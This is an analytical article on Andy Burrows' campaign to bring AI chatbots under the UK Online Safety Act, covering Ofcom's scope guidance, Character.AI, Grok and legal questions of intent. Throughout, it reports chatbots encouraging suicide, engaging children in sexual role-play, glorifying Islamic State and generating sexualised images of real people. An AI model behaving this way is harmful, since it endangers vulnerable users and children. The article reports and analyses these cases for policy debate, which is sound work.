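# Andy Burrows and the Campaign to Bring AI Chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act

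## Andy Burrows, the Molly Rose Foundation and the Online Safety Act

Andy Burrows is the chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity that works on suicide prevention and online safety. Since late 2024 he has campaigned to bring AI chatbots clearly under the Online Safety Act 2023, which puts safety duties on certain websites and apps, enforced by the communications regulator, Ofcom. He argues that the Act leaves it unclear which chatbots it covers and that Ofcom should state this plainly. He now also argues that Parliament should pass new legislation.

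Burrows was head of policy at Citizens Advice, a consumer advice charity, before moving into child protection. According to TechTarget's *Andy Burrows*, he joined the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) in 2017 and led its policy work on online harms and regulation. He began advising the Molly Rose Foundation in October 2023 and later became its first chief executive, according to the foundation's *Andy Burrows Appointed as First MRF CEO*.

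The foundation is named after Molly Russell, who took her own life in November 2017, aged 14, after viewing posts about suicide, depression and anxiety online. Her family and friends set it up in 2018, and her father, Ian Russell, is a co-founder and its chair. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Our People*, it aims to end preventable deaths by suicide "where technology plays a role". By its own count, the UK loses one young person a week in this way, though playing a role is a looser test than causing the death.

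### What the Act requires

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. Most of its duties fall on two kinds of service.

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as an internet service on which one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. Social media platforms, forums, dating apps and file-sharing sites all qualify. A service that has a function for sharing content is covered even if nobody has shared anything, and however little of its content comes from users. A search service is one that is, or includes, a search engine such as Google or Bing, which in practice means a tool for searching more than one website or database.

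The Act can cover services run by companies outside the UK. A service is in scope, meaning the Act's duties apply to it, if it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. A service that meets neither test can also be in scope if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think it presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Some services are exempt, including those that carry only emails, text messages or live one-to-one voice calls.

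A separate part of the Act covers companies that publish pornography themselves, even if users upload nothing. Since 17 January 2025, these companies have had to put robust age checks in front of their material. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* treats them as a separate category and says that a service in more than one category must meet the requirements of each.

The Act places two main sets of duties on user-to-user and search services. The illegal content duties apply to all of them. Each provider must assess the risk that users will encounter criminal content, take steps to reduce that risk, and have systems for removing such content. Providers must also guard against the Act's "priority offences" without waiting for complaints. These offences include terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud, and promoting or facilitating suicide. Providers had to finish their first risk assessments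 by 16 March 2025, and Ofcom could enforce the duties from the next day.

The children's safety duties go further because they also cover legal material. Services that children are likely to use must prevent under-18s from encountering pornography and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also ensure that children have only age-appropriate access to a second tier of material, which includes bullying, hateful content and dangerous stunts. These duties took effect on 25 July 2025, according to *New Child Safety Duties Under the Online Safety Act* (2025), by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

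The difference matters to a suicide prevention charity. If a forum post encouraging suicide breaks the criminal law, mainly the Suicide Act 1961, the forum must take it down. If the post is legal, adults may still read it, but a forum that children are likely to use must keep it from them.

Much of the practical detail is in codes of practice that Ofcom writes separately from the Act. Ofcom must consult on a draft, and the finished code goes to Parliament before it takes effect. The codes list measures that a provider can take to comply, such as having a properly staffed moderation team or an easy way to report a post. The legal requirements also depend on the service's risk and the provider's size and capacity, so a hobby forum does not face the same requirements as a large social media company.

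A company that fails in its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to the government's explainer, *Online Safety Act*, updated in April 2025, senior managers can also be prosecuted in some circumstances, for instance if they fail to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's requests for information. In the most extreme cases, Ofcom can, with a court's agreement, make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop dealing with a site.

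Ofcom has fined platforms that failed to protect users from illegal content and pornography, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). Woodhouse does not expect the Act to be in full operation until mid-2027, and reports that some critics think it threatens free expression, privacy and data security, while others want it strengthened, particularly on AI. Burrows is in the second group.

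### A law about what users show each other

The Act's rules are based on a picture of the internet in which people post things, other people come across them, and a company runs the service where this happens. The government already had this picture before the Act was passed. In April 2019 the Home Office's *Online Harms White Paper factsheet* (2019) described a plan to regulate companies that let users share or discover user-generated content, or interact with each other online. By May 2021 the UK Government's *Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) had "user-to-user service" and "search service" in the heading of its second clause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Bill was already before Parliament.

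Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs in July 2026 that the Act had taken eight years to get from its first idea to that point, which she called "unacceptably slow" (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK online safety rules outpaced by AI, may need yearly review*). Hersey (2025, *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*), who covered Kendall's earlier appearance before a committee, described the Act as drafted before AI chatbots became mainstream.

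The Act's wording reflects the age of its design. One rule covers foreign services that present a risk of significant harm in the UK. For a user-to-user service, that risk has to come from user-generated content, or from search results if the service includes a search engine. The rule does not mention harm from content generated by the company's own software. Where the Act does regulate content that providers publish themselves, that content is pornography. A speaker in a Commons debate of December 2025, which Westminster Brief reproduces, made the same distinction when describing the protections for children, between content that passes "from user to user" and content from the service itself, "such as pornography sites".

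A company's own chatbot, talking privately with one person, does not fit easily into this scheme. The conversation has no second user, and most of what the chatbot writes is not pornography.

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs a Commons select committee, put the point more strongly in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026) quotes her telling the House that the Act was "designed, or fudged" to protect adults from some illegal content and children from harmful content more generally, "but not including generative AI". This is a fair description of what the drafters had in mind, but it is too sweeping about what the Act covers, since the definition of a user-to-user service does not depend on how content was made. If a user posts an AI-made image where others can see it, it is user content like any other.

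### Character.AI and the events of October 2024

Two events involving Character.AI in late October 2024 brought the question into the news in Britain. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company in 2021. Users of its app create characters with names, pictures and personalities, and chat with them or with characters made by others.

First, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had taken his own life that February. According to Pierson's Reuters report, *Mother sues AI chatbot company Character.AI, Google over son's suicide* (2024), she accused Character.AI of causing his death and said he had become addicted to the service and deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The chatbot imitated a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Garcia's court filings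 included transcripts in which her son talked to it about ending his life. Her lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, say that the system had no meaningful safeguards operating when he did so. Character.AI told CBS News that it had protections aimed specifically at suicidal and self-harm behaviour, and that stricter features for under-18s would arrive "imminently". Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* (2024) reported that companion apps were still largely unregulated and that there was little evidence for their makers' frequent claim that they cure loneliness.

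In May 2025 the judge dismissed part of Garcia's case but let the rest go ahead, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it before it reached a jury, along with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Garcia had argued for strict liability, under which a court can hold a company responsible without proof of negligence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who opposes that approach because he thinks it would discourage the use of AI systems that do far more good than harm. The Online Safety Act differs from both positions by requiring companies to assess and reduce risks beforehand and giving a regulator the job of checking.

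The other event concerned Burrows more directly. About a week after Garcia sued, the *Telegraph* reported finding chatbots on Character.AI that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two teenagers had murdered in 2023. One bot used Molly's photograph and a slight misspelling of her name. According to *'A gut punch'*, Carroll's (2024) report for Sky News, it told users that it was an "expert on the final years of Molly's life".

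Character.AI replied that users had made the bots and that it had removed them as soon as it learned of them. The company said it took safety seriously and moderated characters "both proactively and in response to user reports", partly with blocklists that it regularly expanded. Its terms of service already banned impersonating any person. The reply did not explain why a newspaper had found the bots before the company did. The misspelling may be the reason, since a blocklist that looks for exact names would miss it, but the company did not say whether this had happened.

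The foundation called the episode an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation", in a statement quoted in the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Burrows said that creating the bots was a "sickening action" that would bring more heartache to everyone who had known and loved Molly. He told Sky it was "a gut punch to see Character.AI show a total lack of responsibility". Both outlets also quoted him as saying that "stronger regulation of both AI and user-generated platforms cannot come soon enough", a view that pointed towards his later campaign.

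This seems to be Burrows' first public call for regulation of AI, though the foundation's interest in Character.AI began earlier. Ian Russell had criticised the company that January, calling it "an appalling example of AI-driven technology" in a *Telegraph* column available as SACPA's *Vicious AI chatbots reach a new merciless low* (2024). Also in October, the NSPCC, Burrows' former employer, asked the government to bring in its promised AI safety regulation, and Brianna's mother, Esther Ghey, called on those in power to protect children from a rapidly changing digital world.

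Burrows' sentence contains two demands, one to regulate platforms that carry users' content and the other to regulate AI. Britain already had a law for such platforms, the Online Safety Act. It was almost exactly a year old, but its safety duties had not yet begun, so Ofcom could not have penalised Character.AI under them even if the Act covered it. There was no equivalent law for AI. The bots imitating Molly and Brianna involved both user content and AI, because users had made them and an AI model wrote their replies.

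It is also doubtful that the Act would have done much about these bots had its duties been in force. The government's explainer does not include impersonating a dead child in its lists of illegal and harmful content. A bot might well have written something the duties did cover, such as encouragement to self-harm or abuse of the victim, but the families were distressed by the bots' very existence, which is harder to fit under the duties. The Act does require companies to keep to their own terms of service, which would have helped here, but this requirement applies only to the large platforms that Ofcom places in "Category 1". The case for stronger regulation therefore rested partly on what the duties covered, as well as on whether chatbots were in scope.

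In March 2025, after Character.AI had deleted the bots, Fortune (2025) reported that chatbots based on a dead young person had again appeared on the platform, and mentioned the two British cases. From 25 November 2025, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, according to eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator. This was a much larger change than the moderation measures the company had defended a year earlier, and it came while Garcia's case was still before the court.

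The first official response came more quickly in Britain. On 8 November 2024, little more than a week after the *Telegraph* story, Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter explained how Ofcom believed the Act applied, and cited both Sewell Setzer's death and the imitations of Molly and Brianna.

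## Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom addressed the letter to online service providers operating in the UK. It presented the letter as a reminder of what the Act already regulated, because the recent incidents had raised questions about how the law applied to generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt). The letter created no new rules. Lindsey Fussell, then Ofcom's interim director for online safety, signed it.

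The Act has no category for chatbots. Whether one is in scope depends on what the service lets people do. Fussell described four features that bring a service into scope: users can share the chatbot's output with each other, users can make chatbots for other people to talk to, the chatbot searches the web, or it can generate pornography. Each feature corresponds to a definition in the Act, though some fit better than others. Much of the legal difficulty arises because a service can be in scope even though the duties don't cover some of what its chatbot writes.

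### Sharing output with other users

Ofcom considers a site or app a user-to-user service if its users can share a chatbot's output with each other, whether the chatbot is the main feature or a small part of a social network. Ofcom's example is a group chat in which several people talk to one bot. It applies the same rule to AI-made material that users bring in from elsewhere, such as a fraudster's deepfake.

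Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, anything a user makes with "software or an automated tool" is that user's content, so it is user-generated if other users may encounter it, even if the user did not mean anyone else to see it. The law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) applies this rule to Meta AI, where Meta made users' conversations public.

The Act's coverage is less clear for bots that a social network runs itself, such as Meta's AI accounts on Instagram. The network is plainly in scope, but a bot the network controls is not a user. On Winston Taylor's reading, the bot's output is therefore not user-generated content, and the network's duties to act on harmful material do not cover it.

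### Chatbots that users make

Ofcom uses the term "user chatbot" for a bot that a user builds on a platform and offers to others. A platform with a library of these bots is a user-to-user service. Ofcom mentioned bots that mimic real or fictional people, and Character.AI's users had made bots of this kind. It added that any text, images or videos a user chatbot creates are user-generated content.

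The claim about the platform is sound, because once one user uploads a character, others can find it, see its name and picture, and start talking to it. The claim about the bot's replies is weaker. Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, calls it "questionable". Content is user-generated only if another user may encounter it, and Rei-Anderson argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that replies that stay within one person's chat with a bot would probably fail that test.

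Whether a chatbot's reply counts as user-generated content depends on who generates it. If the user who built the bot generates the reply, with the platform's model as a tool, then the person chatting is another user and the reply counts. If the person chatting generates it by typing the prompts, or the company does by running the model, then no other user encounters it. Under section 55, a bot can also count as a user, but only if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control it. Control of a character bot is divided, since a user writes the personality and the company runs the model. Ofcom's reading is reasonable, because the creator decides whom the bot imitates and how it talks, but Ofcom does not explain in its letter how it reached that reading.

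Under the narrower reading, Character.AI would have had duties about the names, pictures and descriptions of the bots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, but not about what the bots told people.

### Searching the web

A search engine has to search more than one website or database, so a shop's help bot that searches only the shop's own site is not a search service. In an example from Ofcom's letter, a chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums is a search service. Under section 57 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, users can search "by any means", including speech and images, so a question to a chatbot can be a search request.

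This brings in many of the best-known products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, which Rei-Anderson points out have all had web search for some time. It is less clear how much of their output the duties cover. The Act defines search results as content that the search engine presents in response to the user's request. Rei-Anderson thinks this covers, at most, the material the chatbot finds, and perhaps not even that when the chatbot searches on the user's behalf. Winston Taylor's lawyers read the definition more broadly, since it is not confined to copies of other people's pages. On their reading, a chatbot's summary of what it found might count. An answer the model writes without searching would be hard to call a search result on either view.

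Under section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a search engine is part of a service only if whoever controls it also controls the rest of the service. A chatbot company that sends its users' questions to another firm's search engine could therefore argue that it has none of its own. But the Act describes running a search engine as enabling users to make requests and generating the responses, and a chatbot company arguably does both. Winston Taylor's lawyers treat the point as open.

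### Generating pornography

Pornography is the one area where the Act clearly applies to a private exchange between a person and a machine. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornography that a provider publishes or displays, expressly including content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it. The drafters evidently had generative tools in mind, but they did not extend this provision to material about suicide or self-harm.

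The rule also exempts text-only content, so a chatbot that writes explicit stories but makes no images or audio falls outside it. The rule requires little of providers beyond age checks. A provider can also take its service out of this part of the Act by preventing it from generating pornography, for example with keyword blockers, according to Covington's Inside Privacy blog, which cites Ofcom's guidance.

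Ofcom has enforced this part of the Act against AI services. By January 2026 it had fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to undress people in photographs, for lacking robust age checks. According to *Online chatbots*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom also began investigating the age checks of Novi Ltd, which offers an AI companion chatbot.

### What Ofcom told providers to do

Ofcom urged providers whose services fit these descriptions to start preparing before the duties began. It highlighted measures from its draft codes, such as naming a person accountable for compliance, taking down illegal posts quickly and making it easy to complain. It offered to answer providers' questions, pointed them to an online tool for checking whether the Act applied to them, and warned that it was ready to fine those that failed to comply.

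These measures suit a forum better than a chatbot. Removing a post protects everyone who has not yet read it, but a chatbot's reply reaches its only reader as soon as the model writes it. Winston Taylor's lawyers consider the takedown and complaints measures "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots and suggest looking at methods platforms use for live streams.

### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six kinds of service or content.

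| Case | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A character bot that one user makes and others can talk to | Yes | The platform is a user-to-user service, because users encounter a bot that another user uploaded. Whether the bot's private replies are user-generated content is open to argument. |
| A group chat with a bot | Yes | Each person can read what the others prompt the bot to write. |
| AI-written text that a user posts on social media | Yes | The text is user-generated content, and it makes no difference that the user wrote it with an automated tool. |
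| A chatbot that searches the live web | Yes, in most cases | It searches more than one website. The duties may cover only what it finds, and the position is less certain if another company controls the search engine. |
| A pornographic image generator | Yes, but mainly for age checks | Section 79 covers images that a tool makes for a single user. |
| A one-to-one chatbot | No | It has no second user, does not search the web and generates no pornography. |

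The result in the last row follows from the definitions. Exchanges between a person and a one-to-one chatbot are "content", which covers anything communicated over an internet service, even privately. But the company controls the bot, so the bot cannot count as a second user under section 55.

Winston Taylor gives Replika, an app that lets people talk to an AI girlfriend, as an example of a chatbot whose users do not encounter each other's content. If a chatbot of this kind encouraged a 14-year-old to self-harm, the Act's illegal content and children's safety duties would not apply to what it wrote, though they would if another child posted the same words on a forum.

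### "Probably not"

In November 2024 Ofcom listed only what was in scope and left providers to work out the rest. It went further on 29 April 2025, when Mark Bunting, its director of online safety strategy delivery, gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Chi Onwurah. Bunting told MPs that the legal position on some technology was "not entirely clear or it is complex" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He thought the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances but not necessarily in all. He said that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act".

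Onwurah then asked him to confirm that large language models such as ChatGPT were not defined in any of the categories the Act regulates. "That is correct," Bunting replied, adding that the Act would cover their output where people shared it. She said this seemed to be a large gap, and he agreed.

Bunting's "probably" was cautious, since the definitions leave little doubt about a chatbot that has only one user and no search function. His answer about ChatGPT was too sweeping, because he did not mention search in that exchange. No category names language models, but Ofcom's own letter had said that a chatbot serving live web results was a search service. An MP who heard only this answer could have concluded that the Act covered ChatGPT only when somebody shared its output.

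Ofcom was still describing its approach as "case by case" that autumn. Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported Bunting's use of the phrase on 11 November, along with Ofcom's admission that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area. To some extent Ofcom has to take this approach, because scope under the Act depends on features, and a company can add web search or a share button in an update. A fixed list of regulated chatbots would soon be out of date, but Ofcom could still publish a general test.

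Politicians were also unsure. The next day a minister told the Commons that the Act covered some chatbots, including those that offered live search or let users contact each other. Onwurah replied that her committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Act covered generative AI, according to the debate on Westminster Brief.

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), published on 18 December, set out the general test. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all three conditions: it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The test gives much the same result as the definitions, and Ofcom published it 13 months after its first letter.

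### Grok, on X and on its own

A scandal involving the chatbot Grok tested this boundary within weeks. The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that the AI company xAI created Grok as a general-purpose chatbot, and that the social network X embedded a version of it in its platform. In early January 2026, there were reports that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children.

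Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks to its users, taken appropriate steps to stop them from seeing illegal images, removed such images quickly and kept pornography away from children. Ofcom had also received a response from xAI and was still considering whether to investigate xAI. X said soon afterwards it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

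On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it was not investigating xAI. It said it was "unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service" because of the way the Act relates to chatbots.

The difference lay in where the images appeared. On X, other users could see and share them, and X, as a user-to-user service, had duties to assess and reduce that risk. In the standalone app, a person could create the same kind of image without anyone else seeing it. Even if the app searched the web for some answers, an image it made from a prompt would not be a search result. That left the rules on pornography, under which Ofcom could ask whether xAI kept children from seeing such images, but not whether it stopped adults from making them. Ofcom said it was considering whether to open a case on xAI's age checks.

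People who made the images could still be breaking the criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children is an offence even if AI made them, and from 6 February it was also an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The gap was in the company's duties under the Act. Data protection law offered another way to pursue xAI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, opened an investigation into both companies on the day of Ofcom's announcement.

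Rei-Anderson found this statement notably less expansive in tone than the 2024 letter. The two documents are compatible, but in the later one Ofcom stressed the limits of its powers and said any change to them was a matter for the government and Parliament.

Even in the case against X, it may be difficult to decide whether the Grok account's posts are user-generated content. They may not be if the account is a bot that X controls. But if the person who prompts Grok is using it as a tool, the images are that person's content and the Act's duties apply. The duties certainly apply once a user reposts an image. In its February statement, Ofcom did not discuss how it would classify the account's own posts.

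The case was still open on 14 October 2026, when Ofcom last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then Ofcom had found that some accounts could, in certain circumstances, reach pornography on X without passing an age check, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about children without making a finding. Ofcom is now concentrating on X's illegal content duties and has not reached even a provisional decision on them.

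## Burrows' argument that the law was unclear

The complaint that the law on chatbots is unclear can mean that nobody is sure whether a service is in scope, which depends on its features. It can also mean that nobody is sure whether a machine's text can be illegal content, since most of the relevant offences depend on what a person intended. Public debate often merges these questions, but a chatbot can be in scope and still produce appalling text that its provider has no duty to treat as illegal.

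### Whose intention counts

The Act defines illegal content by reference to criminal offences, most of which require a particular state of mind as well as an act. For example, a person who encourages someone to take their own life commits an offence only if they intend to encourage or assist suicide. A moderator reading a forum post therefore has to judge what its author intended.

Under section 192 of the Act, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the mental elements, and has no such grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. For content "generated by a bot or other automated tool", subsection (7) requires the provider to ask the same questions about whoever "may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or about the actual controller if the provider knows who that is.

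This works well for a spam bot. If someone writes a message glorifying a terrorist attack and sets a program to post it a thousand times, the provider considers that person's intention. Ofcom seems to have had such bots in mind. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), the statement that accompanied Ofcom's guidance on judging illegal content, described bots as tools that a person has programmed for "a specific or predefined task", often to post content at scale.

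Nobody writes the replies of a language-model chatbot in advance. Suppose a character bot tells a depressed 19-year-old that he would be better off dead. The company that runs the model does not want its customers to die, and the user who created the character may have asked only for a moody boyfriend. The 19-year-old typed the prompts, but the offence concerns another person's suicide, so he cannot commit it against himself. Without evidence that somebody built the bot to do harm, the provider may have no grounds to infer that anyone intended the bot's message.

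The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* raises the same doubt. The paper says that ascribing intent is more convincing when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when it runs on a less predictable AI model. It also says the Act does not expressly deal with whether a bot's actions can be ascribed to its provider or user. That understates section 192(7), which directs attention to whoever controls the bot but leaves open who that is and what follows if the controller intended nothing.

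Section 226 does treat a person who makes an automated tool available on a service as controlling what it generates. But Parliament limited that rule to two subsections of section 226, so it does not determine who controls a bot under section 192. Even if it did, the company would still need the required state of mind.

The problem is much smaller for some offences. Ofcom says that for "making" child sexual abuse material and possessing extreme pornography, posting the content can be enough to infer the mental element. Intent also doesn't matter to the children's safety duties, which cover legal material too. Providers can also avoid judging intent by using their terms of service to ban everything that would be illegal and enforcing the ban, an approach Ofcom expects many to take. The difficulty is greatest when a chatbot encourages an adult towards suicide or terrorism and its provider's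 rules go no further than the law requires.

Jonathan Hall KC, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, raised the terrorism case in early 2024. He had posed as an ordinary member of the public to test chatbots, one of which "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State", according to Silicon Scotland. He concluded that no crime had occurred, writing in the *Telegraph* that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it was hard to identify anyone who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot generated. The Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* quotes him calling the Act "unsuited to sophisticated and generative AI" because it did not allow for chatbots that generate their own material instead of giving "pre-scripted responses".

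Section 192(7) shows that the drafters considered bots, but Hall's objection still stands because the provision requires a person with the necessary state of mind. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) examined seven kinds of terrorism harm that generative AI might cause and judged chatbot radicalisation the most difficult problem. He proposed a ban on creating or possessing computer programs designed to stir up hatred, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. Such an offence would cover someone who builds an extremist bot, because the prosecution could point to what it was designed to do, but not the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that wrote the same things by accident.

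A different reading of the Act would avoid much of this. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, argues in *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, her critique of Ofcom's draft, that content linked to a criminal offence triggers the duties, without any need to show that each person who posts it has committed one. Woods was not writing about AI, but on her approach a company designing a chatbot could treat encouragement of suicide as a type of illegal content and build safeguards against it. The obstacle is section 192, which requires grounds to infer "all elements" of the offence.

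The Molly Rose Foundation had also objected to the draft, saying that its burden of proof was closer to that of a criminal court than a regulator. Ofcom replied that the threshold was lower than the criminal one, but that it had no power to depart from the Act's definition. When Ofcom published its open letter in November 2024, the foundation welcomed it as a "clear signal" but asked Ofcom to clarify whether a bot's output could count as illegal. The question was a good one, because Ofcom had called the output of user chatbots user-generated content in the letter, and such content can be legal. Five weeks later, Ofcom published a description of bots as performing predefined tasks, which did little to answer the question.

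### The statement of April 2025

By the following spring Burrows was much more critical. LBC's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns* (2025), a Press Association report of 29 April, carried his statement on the day Mark Bunting of Ofcom gave evidence to MPs. A few days earlier the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and even sexual role-play with users, including children. Burrows' argument has four premises:

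1. Poorly regulated chatbots are a clear risk to individuals and the public, with dangers ranging from child sexual abuse to violence and suicide.
2. Companies are competing for market share and so release chatbots without basic safeguards.
3. Ofcom has repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots can trigger the illegal content duties.
4. If the Act has loopholes, Ofcom should say so and explain how to close them.

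He concluded that Ofcom should "stop dodging the question".

### How great the risk is

Meta told the *Journal* that the newspaper's tests were manipulative and did not represent how most people used the chatbots. This is a reasonable objection to any claim about how often such conversations happen, because a reporter who spends hours steering a bot towards sex learns little about the average user. But the tests did show how the chatbots would respond to a persistent user, and some teenagers are persistent. Meta changed its products after seeing the results.

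Later reporting on Meta drew on the company's own rules for its chatbots rather than on tests, so it could not be dismissed as based on an unrepresentative sample. In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed internal guidelines that, in the Molly Rose Foundation's summary, suggested Meta's chatbots could have provocative and harmful conversations with young people. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the company had considered the guidelines appropriate and now saw them as a mistake.

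Evidence about suicide is more mixed. The charity Samaritans warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a chatbot may then give information about methods or even encourage self-harm. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) also cites a 2025 study that compared how chatbots and expert clinicians judged suicide risk. The chatbots struggled with intermediate risk more than with very low or very high risk. A person who hints at suicidal thoughts without announcing a plan could easily fall in that middle range. Companies have since updated or replaced the models tested, so the study is a weak guide to how current ones behave.

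Samaritans also reports benefits. People with experience of suicide and self-harm told the charity that chatbots are always available, feel less judgmental than people and can be calming. One adviser said that therapy was expensive and NHS waiting lists very long. The charity cites a survey by Mental Health UK in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. If some of them would otherwise have had no help, any estimate of the harm chatbots do has to include the harm they prevent. Samaritans also fears that people could suffer psychological harm if a company suddenly withdraws a chatbot they have become attached to.

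Chatbot use is widespread among children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and more than half used them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. On the same day, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions and what they could mean for online safety.

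Other surveys found more personal use, partly because their questions were broader. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that 23% of British children who had used a chatbot had asked it for advice, on anything from clothes to mental health, and that 15% of users would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person. In Australia, eSafety's *Talking to machines*, which covers 10- to 17-year-olds, found that only 8% had used a dedicated AI companion. But 54% of those who had used any AI assistant or companion had used one for personal or social reasons, and 20% had sought advice about their mental health, so most of this use probably involves general-purpose assistants. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) points out that the categories also overlap, since a conversation that starts with homework can end up being about a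 quarrel between friends.

None of these figures measures harm. A child whom a chatbot talked out of self-harm and a child whom it encouraged to self-harm would both count as having used a chatbot for someone to talk to. Lonely or distressed children may also be more likely to seek out chatbots, so finding more distress among users would not show that chatbots had caused any of it. The worst outcomes are too rare for a general survey to detect. Individual cases such as Sewell Setzer's show that chatbots can be involved in a death, but not how often. His mother's lawsuit was settled before a jury could decide what had caused his death.

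To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know what chatbots say to vulnerable users and what happens to those users afterwards. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, says that it is researching chatbot services in connection with its duties under the Act. For now, the evidence supports Burrows' claim that there is a clear risk, if "clear risk" means that chatbots can produce dangerous replies and that many children use them. It does not support any particular estimate of how many people they harm. His argument does not depend heavily on such an estimate, because the Act requires companies to assess risks before anyone has counted the injuries.

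A bigger difficulty is that, as Rei-Anderson points out, a chatbot can have harmful effects without generating anything illegal or harmful in itself. For example, a teenager might stop seeing friends because a bot is always available, yet never receive a message that a moderator would remove. Even a clear statement from Ofcom about the illegal content duties would not have helped with that.

### Competition and safeguards

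Burrows attributes poor safeguards to a rush for market share, an explanation that is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Meta twice changed its chatbots after press reports, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats only after a lawsuit and a year of bad publicity. Both companies released products and fixed them later, but this does not establish that competition was the reason, since they could also have misjudged the risks or been unable to predict what their models would do.

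The claim that chatbots lack "basic safeguarding protections" is also too broad when applied to the whole industry. Samaritans says that some platforms have introduced safeguards and that it has advised a range of companies on their chatbots. It describes protections that exist but fail in long or ambiguous conversations.

Burrows' case that Ofcom should explain the law does not depend on the point about competition, which matters more to the choice of remedy. If companies fear that a cautious product will lose users to a less cautious one, voluntary promises will not last, and a rule that applies to all of them would solve a problem none could solve alone. If the failures are mainly technical, companies need better testing methods as much as they need rules.

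### What Ofcom had said

Burrows' charge that Ofcom had "repeatedly declined" to state its position was partly unfair. Ofcom's open letter had said which features brought a chatbot into scope, and in-scope services have illegal content duties unless they are in scope only because of pornography. The charge was stronger on the question of intent, which the foundation had asked about in November. Five months later, it still had no clear answer.

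Bunting gave Ofcom's best defence in his evidence that day. According to LBC, he told MPs that AI-generated content that met the definition of illegal content was treated "exactly the same way as any other type of content". He said the Act was "deliberately drawn in a way that's technology neutral". On this view, Ofcom did not need a special position on chatbots. Covering harmful words however someone produces them keeps a law from going out of date, as laws that name particular technologies soon do.

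The defence works for a person who uses AI to write a threat and then posts it, but less well when a chatbot writes the threat unprompted. AI content is illegal if it meets the definition, but that leaves open whether it can meet a definition that depends on somebody's state of mind. The Act's categories of service are not neutral in effect either, because they depend on users sharing content or searching the web, and a one-to-one chatbot involves neither.

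Burrows' request also faces a constitutional objection, because Ofcom cannot change its own powers, as it pointed out in December 2025. Ofcom might have had practical reasons for caution too. A regulator that announces the limits of its powers shows companies how to design products outside them, and a narrow reading may later weaken its case in court.

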